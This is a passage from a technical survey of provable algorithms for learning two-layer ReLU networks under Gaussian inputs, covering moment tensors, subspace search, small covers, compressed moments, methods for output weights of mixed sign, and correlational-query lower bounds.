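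The experiments used simulated networks with five squared-ReLU units, κ = 2, and input dimension d between 10 and 100. The number of examples needed for every trial to succeed was roughly proportional to d. In a separate comparison with d = 10 and 10,000 examples, gradient descent converged when started from the tensor estimate, but gradient descent on both layers from random weights did not, even with more iterations.

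*Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time* (Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff, 2018) covers noise and exact recovery. The networks have several outputs, so each hidden unit has a vector of output weights. Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff assume that these vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least k outputs, and that the hidden vectors are also linearly independent. With mean-zero noise, their algorithm recovers all the weights to accuracy ε in time polynomial in d, the number of outputs, the noise level, 1/ε and the condition numbers of both weight matrices.

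Without noise, the algorithm recovers the weights exactly, and ε disappears from the bound. The tensor estimate only has to be accurate enough to identify the examples on which each unit is off. Any combination of the outputs that is zero on exactly those examples must be a multiple of that unit's values. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the unit without error.

This method helps little with the single-output networks considered so far. Bakshi and colleagues have an algorithm for noise-free labels that handles fewer than k outputs in time κ^O(k) times a polynomial in the other parameters. However, it requires that no unit's output weights be a non-negative multiple of another's. With one output, this allows at most two units, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight. They also prove that the number of examples and the running time in their recovery problem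 must grow at least linearly with the condition number.

Awasthi and colleagues return to a single output and add a constant term bᵢ to each unit. The spike in the second derivative then moves away from zero, and the coefficient of uᵢ^⊗m, before the division by √(m!), becomes

(−1)^m aᵢ He_{m−2}(bᵢ) φ(bᵢ).

However, if bᵢ = 1, then He₂(bᵢ) = 0, and the unit is missing from the order-4 tensor. They prove that two consecutive Hermite polynomials cannot both be close to zero at the same point. A unit missing from the order-4 tensor therefore appears in the order-3 tensor, so they decompose both and merge the two lists of directions. The ratio of a unit's degree-3 coefficient to its degree-2 coefficient is −bᵢ, which gives its constant term. The degree-1 moment determines the signs.

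The factor φ(bᵢ) shrinks very quickly as bᵢ grows, and is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ at bᵢ = 5. A polynomial number of examples is therefore enough only if the constant terms are at most of order √log(1/ε), ignoring the other parameters. If some constant terms are larger, the algorithm approximates the sum of the units that have them by a linear function. It still predicts well, with a network of at most k + 2 units.

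Ge, Lee and Ma used the same moments differently, to design a training objective for gradient descent.

### The size of the tensors and nearly equal directions

An order-m tensor has dᵐ entries. In 100 dimensions, that is 10⁸ at order 4 and 10²⁰ at order 10. The number of examples also grows quickly. The bound by Diakonikolas and Kane contains the binomial coefficient "d + m choose m", which for d = 100 is about 4.6 million at order 4 and 47 trillion at order 10.

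Order 4 is enough when the hidden vectors are linearly independent and well conditioned. Without these assumptions, algorithms need higher orders. For output weights of both signs, Diakonikolas and Kane use moments up to an order proportional to k, and writing these down takes time d^Ω(k), meaning d to a power at least proportional to k. For positive weights, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) need an order of only about log(k/ε). A tensor of that order still has about d^log(k/ε) entries, which grows faster than any polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, so a polynomial-time algorithm cannot write it out in full.

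Tensor decomposition also breaks down when two directions nearly coincide. For two units with output weights of 1 and a small angle θ between them, the smaller nonzero eigenvalue of the degree-2 moment is about 0.2θ², or 0.002 at θ = 0.1. Without label noise, the estimate of the moment along the corresponding eigenvector has a standard error of about 2/√n for n examples. Reducing this error to the size of the eigenvalue takes about a million examples at θ = 0.1 and 10 billion at θ = 0.01. These sample sizes are only enough to begin to detect the plane containing the two directions, which must be done before separating them within it.

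Chen and colleagues explain why merging nearly equal units and decomposing the merged network's tensor fails, even though such units act like one unit and the merged network's directions are well separated. Suppose we merge directions that are closer than some distance γ, so that the remaining ones are at least γ apart. The learner can estimate only the original network's tensor, which differs from the merged network's because merging moved some directions by up to γ. Separating directions that are γ apart requires a tensor with an error much smaller than γ, and merging alone can cause a larger error. Choosing a smaller γ doesn't help, because the decomposition then requires a smaller error too.

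## Positive output weights: subspace search, small covers and compressed moments

Recovering the weights becomes difficult when hidden directions nearly coincide or are nearly dependent. If all the output weights are positive, a learner that only has to predict can avoid this difficulty. Three algorithms published between 2020 and 2024 do so using the even-order moments from the previous section, without assumptions about the hidden directions.

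### Why positive weights help

Units with positive weights cannot cancel. In the previous section's formula for the degree-2 matrix M,

vᵀMv = Σ aᵢ(uᵢ·v)²,

no term on the right is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. In the direction v = uᵢ it is at least aᵢ, whatever the other units are, so every unit with a sizeable output weight shows up in M. Conversely, if vᵀMv is small, every such unit is nearly perpendicular to v, and f hardly changes as x moves along v.

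This fails when the signs are mixed. Consider

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) − ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2).

The first two directions are perpendicular, and so are the last two. Each pair contributes the identity on the plane, but with opposite signs, so M is zero. The function is not zero, since it is about −0.41 at x = (1, 0). If the plane lies in a 100-dimensional input space, M contains no information about where it is.

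### Searching a grid inside a subspace

The function f depends on x only through the k numbers uᵢ·x. A learner that knew the span of the hidden directions could therefore ignore the rest of the input and solve a k-dimensional problem. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) find an approximate span and search inside it:

1. Estimate M from the average of y(xxᵀ − I).
2. Compute the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and let V be the subspace they span.
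3. Lay a grid of vectors over a ball in V. Each grid vector represents one possible unit, with its length as the output weight.
4. For every choice of k grid vectors, measure the squared error of the resulting network on fresh examples. Output the best network.

V is only close to the true span, because the learner has an estimate M̂ instead of M. Suppose that vᵀM̂v and vᵀMv differ by at most δ for every unit vector v. M has at most k nonzero eigenvalues, so all the eigenvalues of M̂ after the top k are at most δ. Now take the part of uᵢ that is perpendicular to V. Call its length r and its direction v. Then vᵀM̂v ≤ δ, so vᵀMv ≤ 2δ. Because the weights are positive, vᵀMv is also at least aᵢ(uᵢ·v)² = aᵢr². Therefore

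aᵢr² ≤ 2δ.

A unit with a large output weight must lie close to V, and a unit with a small weight has little effect on f even if it lies far from V. If the output weights sum to 1, replacing every uᵢ by its projection onto V changes f by at most √(kδ) in L2 distance, so estimating M to accuracy about ε²/k is enough. The number of examples this takes is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors.

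The condition number does not appear in this argument. The learner can miss a direction in which M is small without adding much error, because f barely depends on that direction. For the two units whose directions u and v are 0.1 radians apart, just detecting the plane that contains them took about a million examples. With far fewer, the second eigenvector of M̂ may be mostly noise, but the first is still close to the direction of u + v. Projecting both units onto that direction gives ReLU((u + v)·x), the merged network from the section on recovery, and its L2 distance from f is only 0.007.

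When k is small, subspace search tries far fewer candidates than the brute-force search in the first section. For d = 10, k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the brute-force search had over 10^32 choices of hidden directions. The same grid spacing inside a two-dimensional subspace leaves fewer than 3 million, a number that doesn't depend on d. But with k = 10, the number of candidate networks still has about 185 digits.

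The algorithm uses Õ(d)·poly(k/ε) examples, where Õ hides logarithmic factors, and runs in time poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^O(k²). For a fixed accuracy, the running time is polynomial in d as long as k is at most about √(log d), up to smaller factors. This limit grows slowly with d, and √(log d) is only about 3.7 when d is one million.

Even so, no polynomial-time algorithm was previously known for k = 3. Earlier methods for positive networks recovered the weights, which requires well-conditioned hidden vectors. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the case k = 2 follows easily from that work, probably because two unit vectors can be nearly dependent only if they are nearly parallel or nearly opposite, while three can be dependent even when each pair is 120 degrees apart. Vempala and Wilmes took a different approach, proving that gradient descent can learn low-degree polynomials, but this takes time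 exponential in 1/ε even for a single ReLU.

The subspace argument also covers other activation functions. The activation must be non-negative, have bounded slope, and have a positive mean and a positive degree-2 Hermite coefficient.

### Polynomials that vanish on the hidden directions

The grid search is slow because it treats every direction in V as a possible hidden direction, although there are only k hidden directions. *Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* uses higher moments to rule out most of V.

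The two-unit example from the previous section had hidden directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) within their plane. The polynomial

p(v) = v₂(4v₁ − 3v₂)

is zero at both. It is also zero along the two lines through them and nowhere else in the plane. A learner that knew p would have to search only those two lines.

Such polynomials always exist once the degree is high enough. For example, a homogeneous polynomial of degree m = 2 in k = 100 variables, meaning one whose terms all have degree 2, has 5,050 coefficients. Requiring p(uᵢ) = 0 for all 100 hidden directions imposes only 100 linear conditions on these coefficients, so the polynomials that satisfy them form a space of dimension at least 4,950.

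To find this space, the learner uses the quantity

Q(p) = Σ aᵢ p(uᵢ)².

Since p² has degree 2m, Q(p) is a linear function of the moment Σ aᵢuᵢ^⊗2m, which the learner can estimate from the labels. Because the weights are positive, Q(p) can be zero only if p vanishes at every hidden direction with a nonzero weight, whereas with mixed signs the terms could cancel. Subspace search is the case m = 1, where the polynomials are linear, Q is given by the matrix M, and the points where every p with Q(p) = 0 vanishes form the span of the hidden directions.

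With estimated moments, the learner keeps the polynomials for which Q is small. These nearly vanish at every hidden direction whose output weight is not negligible. The learner then lists candidates for these directions, using an ε-cover of the set where the polynomials nearly vanish. An ε-cover is a finite list of points such that every point in the set is within ε of one on the list.

The length of this list depends on the dimension D of the set where the polynomials vanish exactly. At most k polynomials of degree m are linearly independent on this set. A set of dimension D has at least "D + m − 1 choose m" independent ones, so this binomial coefficient is at most k. For k = 100, D can be as large as 100 at degree 1, but at most 13 at degree 2 and 7 at degree 3. In general, D is at most of order m·k^(1/m).

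A low dimension does not guarantee a short list, since even a curve can wind through a large part of a ball. The hidden directions also lie near the zero set, but not necessarily on it. The paper's main geometric theorem handles both difficulties. Its proof fixes a few coordinates at a time, covers their values with a fine grid and substitutes each grid point into the polynomials. This usually leaves many polynomials of degree m − 1 in the other coordinates, and the argument repeats. At some grid points too many polynomials become almost zero, but those points all lie near a low-dimensional subspace, which the proof covers separately. The proof also gives an algorithm for computing the list.

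The list may contain far more than k candidates, and the learner doesn't need to know which are real. It builds a ReLU unit from each one and finds the non-negative output weights that give the smallest squared error. This fit is a convex problem, so it takes time polynomial in the length of the list, whereas the subspace search had to try every combination of k grid vectors. The drawback is that the learned hypothesis has many more than k units.

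This fitting step also works in cases where the low-order moments do not determine the hidden directions. Suppose the directions are k vectors evenly spaced over a half-circle in some plane, all with the same output weight. Rotating them all by half the gap between neighbours changes none of the even moments below order 2k, so those moments cannot determine the directions. They do determine the plane, and a list of about π/ε points covers its unit circle. The fitting step then chooses weights for these points.

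Raising the degree shortens the list but requires higher moments. After the reduction to k dimensions, the algorithm needs

O(d²k²/ε⁶) + (km/ε)^O(m) examples and time poly(dk/ε) + (km/ε)^O(m²k^(1/m)).

When m = log k, k^(1/m) is a constant, and the running time becomes poly(dk/ε) + (k/ε)^O(log² k). This is quasi-polynomial in k because the exponent grows only as a power of log k. If m is fixed, the number of examples is polynomial, but the running time is exponential in a small power of k.

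### Moment tensors in compressed form

Diakonikolas and Kane (2024), in *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models*, do not look for the hidden directions at all. They approximate f by the low-degree part of its Hermite expansion,

f(x) ≈ Σ ⟨T_m, H_m(x)⟩, with m running from 0 to n,

where T_m = c_m Σ aᵢuᵢ^⊗m is the Hermite moment and the brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add". The ReLU coefficients c_m shrink like m^(−5/4), so the L2 error from stopping at degree n shrinks like n^(−3/4). Reaching L2 error ε takes a degree of order ε^(−4/3). (The paper gives ε^(−2/3), which is the right exponent if ε bounds the squared error.)

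If the output weights sum to 1 and the missing degrees may account for half the permitted error, n = 8 is enough for ε = 0.1. But an order-8 tensor in 100 dimensions has 10^16 entries, too many for the learner to write out or estimate one by one, so it needs a shorter description of the tensor.

The moments can be compressed because there are only k units. The order-2r moment, Σ aᵢ uᵢ^⊗r ⊗ uᵢ^⊗r, can be arranged as a d^r × d^r matrix. Its rank is at most k, and its columns lie in the span of the k tensors uᵢ^⊗r, so k numbers are enough to describe any tensor in that span.

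The algorithm finds these spans one order at a time. For r = 1, it uses the top k eigenvectors of the degree-2 matrix, as in the subspace search, to map d-dimensional vectors to k numbers. Given a map that compresses order-r tensors to k numbers, it writes uᵢ^⊗(r+1) as uᵢ^⊗r ⊗ uᵢ and compresses only the first factor, which leaves dk numbers. In these coordinates, the moment of order 2r + 2 is a dk × dk matrix, which the algorithm can estimate by averaging. The top k singular vectors of this matrix give the map for order r + 1.

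For d = 100 and k = 10, the largest matrix in this process has a million entries. The final map for order 8 is a chain of eight matrices with 71,000 entries in total. Finding it involves moments up to order 16, and the full order-16 tensor would have 10^32 entries.

The learner must also compress each example's contribution without first writing out its Hermite tensor. This would be easy if the tensor were a power such as x^⊗m, because one can multiply by x and compress, then multiply by x and compress again. Hermite tensors also contain lower-order terms, but they satisfy

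H_m(x) = E[Re((x + iz)^⊗m)]/√(m!),

where i is the square root of −1, Re takes the real part, and the average is over an independent standard Gaussian vector z. In one dimension with m = 2, for example, the average of (x + iz)² is x² − 1. The learner therefore draws z itself and compresses the powers of x + iz one factor at a time.

Errors at one order carry over to the next. Each hidden direction has length one, so every step adds about the same amount of error, and the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. The proof bounds the error of each step with the same positivity argument as in the subspace search. Li and Liu introduced this kind of compression in 2022 to separate mixtures of Gaussians. Diakonikolas and Kane extended it to any moments that a learner can build up one factor at a time.

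To predict at a new input, the learner compresses the input's Hermite tensors in the same way, takes their dot products with the compressed moments and adds the results. The hypothesis is therefore a polynomial of degree n in compressed form, not a ReLU network.

The total running time is poly(d, k)·2^poly(1/ε). The exponential factor arises because the variance of the estimates can grow exponentially with the order of the moment. A ReLU needs high-order moments because its kink makes its Hermite coefficients shrink slowly. For cosine units of bounded frequency, the coefficients shrink so fast that degree O(log(1/ε)) is enough, and the same algorithm runs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε.

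### How the three compare

| Algorithm | Examples | Time | Hypothesis | Not polynomial in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace search (Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020) | Õ(d)·poly(k/ε) | poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^O(k²) | positive network with at most k units | k |
| Small covers (*Small Covers*, 2020) | O(d²k²/ε⁶) + (k/ε)^O(log k) | poly(dk/ε) + (k/ε)^O(log² k) | positive network with many more than k units | k |
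| Compressed moments (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2024) | poly(d, k)·2^poly(1/ε) | poly(d, k)·2^poly(1/ε) | compressed low-degree polynomial | 1/ε |

Whether small covers or compressed moments are faster depends on the accuracy ε. With k = 10 and the hidden constants in the exponents set to 1, the non-polynomial factor in the running time at ε = 0.1 is 10^200 for the subspace search, about 4 × 10^10 for small covers and 2^8, or 256, for compressed moments. At ε = 0.01, the required Hermite degree rises from 8 to about 140, so the factor for compressed moments is about 10^42, compared with 10^16 for small covers. The true constants are probably much larger than 1, so these figures illustrate how running time grows and are not estimates of actual running times.

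Diakonikolas and Kane point out the same trade-off. Their algorithm was the first to run in time polynomial in d and k for an error that shrinks as d and k grow, but it does so only for errors down to about 1/log^c(dk), for some constant c > 0. For an error as small as 1/k, the small-cover algorithm is faster. Neither algorithm runs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε together. The October 2026 algorithms of Zheng and Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) were the first to do so.

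## Output weights of both signs

The algorithms for positive weights rely on sums such as Σ aᵢ(uᵢ·v)², in which no term is negative. When output weights have both signs, units can cancel in the function itself, which limits the accuracy that any learner can guarantee. They can also cancel in the moments, so a learner that relies on moments must use moments of order up to about k.

### Why relative error is impossible

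The first section gave an example by Diakonikolas and Kane in which relative error breaks down:

f(x) = ReLU(u·x) + ReLU(v·x) − ReLU((u + v)·x).

This f is nonzero for only a fraction θ/π of inputs, where θ is the angle between the unit vectors u and v. As Diakonikolas and Kane (2023) point out, no fixed number of examples is enough for every θ, because at a small enough angle all the labels are probably zero. The labels would also be zero for −f, so the learner outputs the same hypothesis h for both. Since f and −f are 2‖f‖ apart in L2 distance, h is at least ‖f‖ away from one of them, a relative error of at least 100%.

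The learner therefore needs a bound R on the sum of the absolute output weights, and ε has to be an absolute error. Even with this bound and no noise, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to R^(2/3). Scaling f up to an L2 norm of 1 raises the sum of its absolute weights to about 17/θ^(3/2), or 17,000 at θ = 0.01, and the learner needs about π/θ examples to get one with a nonzero label.

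### Moments that vanish up to order k

The previous section gave a four-unit network whose degree-2 matrix is zero. It belongs to a family that Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) used for their hardest examples. Take an even number k of directions, evenly spaced over a half-circle in some plane, with output weights alternating between +1 and −1. If v is the unit vector at angle φ in that plane, then

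Σ aᵢ(uᵢ·v)^m = Σ (−1)^j cos^m(φ − πj/k), with j running from 0 to k − 1.

For even m, cos^m is a sum of cosine waves with even frequencies up to m. Summing such a wave over these k angles with alternating signs gives zero if its frequency is below k, so every even moment below order k vanishes. With k = 10, the first nonzero even moment has order 10.

The degree-1 moment can still reveal one direction in the plane. Pairing each unit with another that has the opposite direction and the same output weight cancels this moment, so it no longer reveals that direction.

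### From tensors to points on a line

Chen and colleagues (2023) gave the first algorithm for mixed signs that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε for any fixed k, with no assumptions about the hidden directions. Chen and Narayanan later simplified it. Both algorithms choose a random unit vector g and contract each even-order moment along it until only a matrix is left:

M_ℓ = Σ aᵢ zᵢ^(ℓ−2) uᵢuᵢᵀ, where zᵢ = uᵢ·g.

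Even moments do not depend on the signs of the directions, so we can take every zᵢ to be non-negative.

In the four-unit example, M₂ is zero, but M₄ has two nonzero eigenvalues, ρ²/2 and −ρ²/2, where ρ is the length of the projection of g onto the plane. Their eigenvectors span the plane. For a random g in 100 dimensions, ρ² is 0.02 on average, so the eigenvalues are only about 0.01 in size.

With probability at least 4/5, the distance between zᵢ and zⱼ equals the distance between uᵢ and uⱼ up to factors polynomial in k and d. Nearby units therefore map to nearby points on a line, and distant units stay reasonably far apart.

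Adding up the matrices M₂, M₄, M₆ and so on with suitable coefficients gives

Σ aᵢ p(zᵢ²) uᵢuᵢᵀ

for any polynomial p. If p equals +1 at the units with positive weights and −1 at those with negative weights, this matrix is Σ |aᵢ|uᵢuᵢᵀ. All its terms are now positive, and subspace search works as before. A polynomial of degree k − 1 can do this whenever the values zᵢ² are all different.

However, suppose one unit has zᵢ² = 0.20 and a positive weight, and another has zᵢ² = 0.21 and a negative weight. Then p has to fall from 1 to −1 over a distance of 0.01, which requires a slope of −200 somewhere. Closer points require larger coefficients in p, and these coefficients multiply the errors in the estimated moments.

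### Clumping units at several scales

Two close units act almost like one, so Chen and colleagues group such units into clumps. If different clumps are at least γ apart, the coefficients of p can be as large as about 1/γ^k. These coefficients also multiply the error from treating each clump as one unit, so the units inside a clump have to be within about γ^k of each other, ignoring the dependence on d and constants in the exponent.

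Clumping at scale γ works if no distance between two points lies between γ^k and γ. For k = 3 and γ = 0.1, no two points may be between 0.001 and 0.1 apart. If some are, the analysis tries γ = 0.001, which works if no distance lies between 10⁻⁹ and 0.001. Each failure means that at least two clumps at the smaller scale merge at the larger one. This can happen at most k − 1 times, so either some scale works or all the points are close enough for one clump.

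The distances between neighbouring units can fall in each forbidden range in turn, so the scale that works may be as small as ε^(k^k). The running time would then be (d/ε)^(k^O(k)).

To avoid such tiny scales, Chen and colleagues learn the network in stages. To learn one unit, they need only a scale at which every other point is either very close to that unit or far from it, and this scale need not be as small. A large gap splits the line of points into two groups. If the points in the smaller group are not all very close together, another gap splits that group again. Keeping the smaller group each time at least halves the number of points, so this can happen only about log k times. The smallest scale needed is then about ε^(k^O(log k)).

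The algorithm computes the top k eigenvectors of each matrix M₂, M₄, …, M_(2k+2). It searches a grid in their joint span for hidden directions and output weights, subtracts the units it finds from f, and repeats the process on what remains. It ignores a clump whose total weight is close to zero. Once all the remaining units are nearly parallel, it replaces them with two ReLU units that point in opposite directions. The algorithm cannot determine which of these cases applies, so it tries every possibility and keeps the network with the smallest error on fresh examples.

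Subtracting an imperfect estimate leaves an error that grows from stage to stage. An error of ξ in one stage can become roughly ξ^(1/k^O(log k)) in the next. If each stage found only one unit, k stages would take as long as using a single tiny scale. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a suitable choice of clumps, the algorithm finishes in O(log k) stages. Its running time is (d/ε)^h(k), where h(k) = k^O(log² k) and ε bounds the squared error.

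### Isolating a cluster with a polynomial

Chen and Narayanan show that the stages are unnecessary. They use a polynomial that is 1 on a whole cluster of units and 0 on all others. Matching the sign of every unit would instead require a polynomial that changes quickly between close points.

Write xᵢ for zᵢ², let I be the cluster, and suppose that every point outside it is at least Δ from every point inside it. The polynomial is

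p(x) = ∏ [1 − ∏ (x − xᵢ)/(xⱼ − xᵢ)],

where the outer product runs over the points xⱼ outside the cluster and the inner product over the points xᵢ inside it. At a point in the cluster, every inner product contains a zero factor, so every bracket is 1 and p = 1. At a point xⱼ outside the cluster, the inner product for that j is 1, so its bracket is 0 and p = 0.

The denominators contain only distances between a point inside the cluster and one outside it. Two units in the cluster can be arbitrarily close, or even equal, without making any coefficient large. For example, if the cluster is {0.20, 0.21} and the only other point is 0.80, then

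p(x) = 1 − (x − 0.20)(x − 0.21)/0.354,

and moving 0.21 closer to 0.20 hardly changes it. In general, the coefficients are at most (1/Δ)^O(k²), and the degree is |I|(k − |I|), where |I| is the number of units in the cluster. The degree is therefore never more than k²/4.

Using this p in the sum of matrices leaves only the cluster's terms, Σ aᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ over i in I. Their sum is nearly equal to A·uuᵀ, where A is the cluster's total weight and u is any one of its directions. Suppose every M_ℓ is close to zero in the directions perpendicular to a subspace V. Then any combination of these matrices with bounded coefficients is also small in those directions, and so is A·uuᵀ. Therefore u must lie close to V unless A is negligible, in which case the units in the cluster nearly cancel and the learner can leave them out.

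Only the proof uses p and the clusters. The algorithm estimates M_ℓ for every even ℓ up to 2k² + 2 and keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed a cutoff. It combines them into a subspace V of at most k dimensions and searches a grid inside V. Reducing V to k dimensions matters because searching the full joint span would put k⁴ in the exponent of the search time instead of k².

The running time is (dkR/ε)^O(k²), where ε now bounds the L2 error. Chen and Narayanan call their learner proper, but its output is a linear function plus at most k weighted absolute values. Writing this output with ReLUs alone may take up to 2k + 2 units.

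The k² in the exponent comes partly from the worst-case degree of p. If every important cluster has only a constant number of units, the degree is proportional to k, and the number of examples depends on d only as d^O(k).

### Small low-order moments force small high-order ones

Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), working independently at about the same time, do without clusters. Their algorithm has three steps:

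1. Estimate the Hermite moments of f up to order 4k, each to within (ε/k)^(Ck) for a large constant C.
2. For a vector v, multiply each estimated moment by v along one index, and let Q(v) be the sum of the squared sizes of the results. Let V be the k-dimensional subspace in which the quadratic form Q is largest.
3. Project the inputs onto V, estimate the Hermite moments there up to a degree of order ε^(−4/3), and output the polynomial with these moments.

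V need not contain the hidden directions, since units that nearly cancel may barely affect the moments. Step 2 only ensures that replacing each uᵢ by its projection onto V hardly changes the moments up to order 4k. The polynomial in step 3 can use moments of much higher order. For three units and ε = 0.01, 4k is 12, while ε^(−4/3) is about 460. The proof must also show that the projection hardly changes these higher moments.

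This follows from a fact about ordinary numbers. Let w₁, …, w_k be any real numbers, let x₁, …, x_k lie between −1 and 1, and define S_t = Σ wᵢxᵢ^t. Then for every t ≥ k,

|S_t| ≤ (t choose k − 1)·(2k)^k·max(|S₀|, …, |S_(k−1)|).

So if the first k of these sums are tiny, the later ones are small too, no matter how close together the xᵢ are. For k = 2 and x₁ ≠ x₂, the sums satisfy

S_t = [(x₁^t − x₂^t)/(x₁ − x₂)]·S₁ − x₁x₂·[(x₁^(t−1) − x₂^(t−1))/(x₁ − x₂)]·S₀.

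Both divisions are exact, so the denominators cause no trouble when x₁ and x₂ are close. The first fraction equals x₁^(t−1) + x₁^(t−2)x₂ + … + x₂^(t−1), which has t terms, none larger than 1 in absolute value. The second has t − 1 such terms. Therefore |S_t| ≤ t|S₁| + (t − 1)|S₀|. If x₁ = x₂, the bound holds by continuity.

The proof for general k works in the same way. Dividing x^t by (x − x₁)…(x − x_k), which is zero at every xᵢ, leaves a remainder of degree at most k − 1 that equals x^t at every xᵢ. So S_t is a combination Σ c_a S_a with a running from 0 to k − 1. Cramer's rule gives each c_a as a ratio of two determinants. The denominator is a product of differences between the xᵢ, and it again divides the numerator exactly. Up to sign, the quotient is a Schur polynomial, a type of symmetric polynomial whose coefficients are never negative. No xᵢ exceeds 1 in absolute value, so |c_a|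 is largest when every xᵢ equals 1. Diakonikolas and Kane bound the sum of these largest values by (t choose k − 1)(2k)^k.

For k = 3 and t = 10, the three coefficients are at most 36, 80 and 45 in absolute value, which add up to 161. A cruder argument would write each S_t in terms of the previous three sums and bound each step separately. Each step can multiply the bound by 7, so the eight steps from t = 3 to t = 10 would give a factor of nearly 6 million. That factor grows exponentially with t, while the Schur bound grows only like t^(k−1).

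To apply the result to moments, Diakonikolas and Kane replace the products of numbers with symmetrised products of vectors. They use 2k vectors, the hidden directions with weights aᵢ and their projections onto V with weights −aᵢ, so the sums are the changes in the moments. Only even orders matter, so they apply the result to the order-2 tensors uᵢ⊗uᵢ, which is why step 1 goes up to order 4k. The changes at higher orders are then at most (k/ε)^O(k) times the largest change at low order. Step 1 requires enough accuracy to keep the higher-order changes small despite this factor.

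The total running time is (dk/ε)^O(k) for L2 error ε and R = 1. The learner is improper because it outputs a polynomial. Diakonikolas and Kane expect, but do not prove, that time (dk/ε)^O(k²) would be enough to output a sum of slightly smoothed ReLU units.

### Selecting examples with large labels

The three algorithms above use the labels only in averages of y times some function of x. The next section explains why any algorithm of this kind needs time d^Ω(k). Chen, Klivans and Meka had already found a way around this in 2020, called filtered PCA. They average xxᵀ − I over only those examples whose labels exceed a threshold τ in absolute value:

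M_τ = E[1(|y| > τ)(xxᵀ − I)],

where 1(|y| > τ) is 1 if |y| > τ and 0 otherwise. If v is perpendicular to all the hidden directions, then v·x is independent of the label and M_τv = 0. Every eigenvector of M_τ with a nonzero eigenvalue therefore lies in the span of the hidden directions.

The four-unit example shows why such eigenvectors exist even though the unfiltered matrix is zero. In this example, |f(x)| is at most 0.71r, where r is the length of the projection of x onto the plane. A label above 1 in absolute value thus requires r² > 2, whereas the average of r² over all inputs is exactly 2. The selected inputs therefore have longer projections than average, so M₁ has a positive eigenvalue. For other networks, a bound on the slope of f likewise ensures that labels above a high enough threshold come only from inputs with long projections.

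This argument guarantees finding only one direction. An input with a large component in that direction can have a large label regardless of its other components, so raising the threshold may not reveal anything new. To find the next direction, the algorithm guesses a network on the subspace W found so far, subtracts its output from the labels, and selects the examples with large remainders. If W already accounts for f to within the target error, the search can stop. Otherwise, one of the guesses leaves remainders that reveal a new direction. The algorithm tries every network on a fine grid, both for these guesses and for its final hypothesis.

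The method's running time is exponential in k and 1/ε because of the grid, but its dependence on d is only d², up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of units. The method also works for deeper ReLU networks.

### Running times

| Algorithm | Running time | What ε bounds | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Klivans and Meka | d²·2^poly(k/ε), for bounded slope | squared error | ReLU network |
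| Chen and colleagues (2023) | (d/ε)^h(k), with h(k) = k^O(log² k) | squared error | ReLU network |
| Chen and Narayanan | (dkR/ε)^O(k²) | L2 error | linear function plus at most k absolute values |
| Diakonikolas and Kane (2023) | (dk/ε)^O(k), for R = 1 | L2 error | polynomial on a k-dimensional subspace |

For d = 100, k = 3 and ε = 0.1, and with the constants in the exponents set to 1, (dk/ε)^k is about 3 × 10^10 and (dk/ε)^(k²) is about 2 × 10^31. The true values are far larger. With three units, the first step of Diakonikolas and Kane's algorithm alone involves a tensor of order 12, which has 10^24 entries in 100 dimensions. When the hidden directions are linearly independent, one of Chen, Klivans and Meka's bounds for filtered PCA has k⁵/ε² in the exponent. For the same k and ε, that bound has more than 10,000 digits. Filtered PCA has the advantage only when k and ε are fixed and d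 is extremely large.

Two later papers improve on filtered PCA. Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, find the span of the hidden directions from a number of examples proportional to d when the dimension of the span is fixed, and they allow units with constant terms. They do not work out how the number of examples depends on the dimension of the span or on the accuracy. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models*, remove the dependence on the number of units, k, for networks of bounded slope without constant terms. Their running time is still exponential in a power of K/ε, where K is the dimension of the span. Their result helps when the directions of many units span only a few dimensions, but K equals k if the hidden directions are linearly independent.

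Learning is much easier when the learner can choose its inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) cite a 2021 algorithm, also by Chen, Klivans and Meka, that queries f at inputs it chooses. It learns networks with constant terms and output weights of both signs in time polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and the bounds on the weights and constant terms.

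## A lower bound for algorithms that use only correlations

Most of the algorithms described so far use the labels only by averaging y times some function of x. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) proved that no algorithm restricted to such averages can learn networks with output weights of both signs in time polynomial in d and k. The restriction matters because the networks used in their proof are no longer hard to learn if the algorithm can also use averages of y².

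### Correlational queries

A correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithm learns about the target network f by querying an oracle, without access to individual examples. The network is scaled to have mean square at most 1. For each query, the algorithm chooses a function q of the input, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ > 0, and the oracle returns some number within τ of E[f(x)q(x)]. The algorithm can base each query on earlier answers, and it finally outputs a hypothesis.

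With real data, one would answer a query by averaging y·q(x) over n examples. Without label noise, this average has a standard error of at most 1/√n, so a tolerance of 0.01 requires about 10,000 examples. The oracle is less helpful than an average because its error can be any value of size up to τ, including the most misleading one, while the error of an average is random.

Gradient descent on squared loss fits this model. If the hypothesis h has adjustable weights θ, the gradient with respect to θ is

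∇E(h(x) − y)² = 2E[h(x)∇h(x)] − 2E[y∇h(x)].

The first term contains no labels, so the learner can compute it from the known input distribution. Each coordinate of the second term is a correlational query, up to scaling. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) requires only that q have mean square at most 1, which also allows Hermite polynomials.

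The moment methods for ReLU sums are therefore CSQ algorithms. Diakonikolas and Kane (2023) put their own algorithm in this class, along with subspace search, small covers and the 2023 algorithm of Chen and colleagues. The fully polynomial algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) for positive weights can also run on correlational queries.

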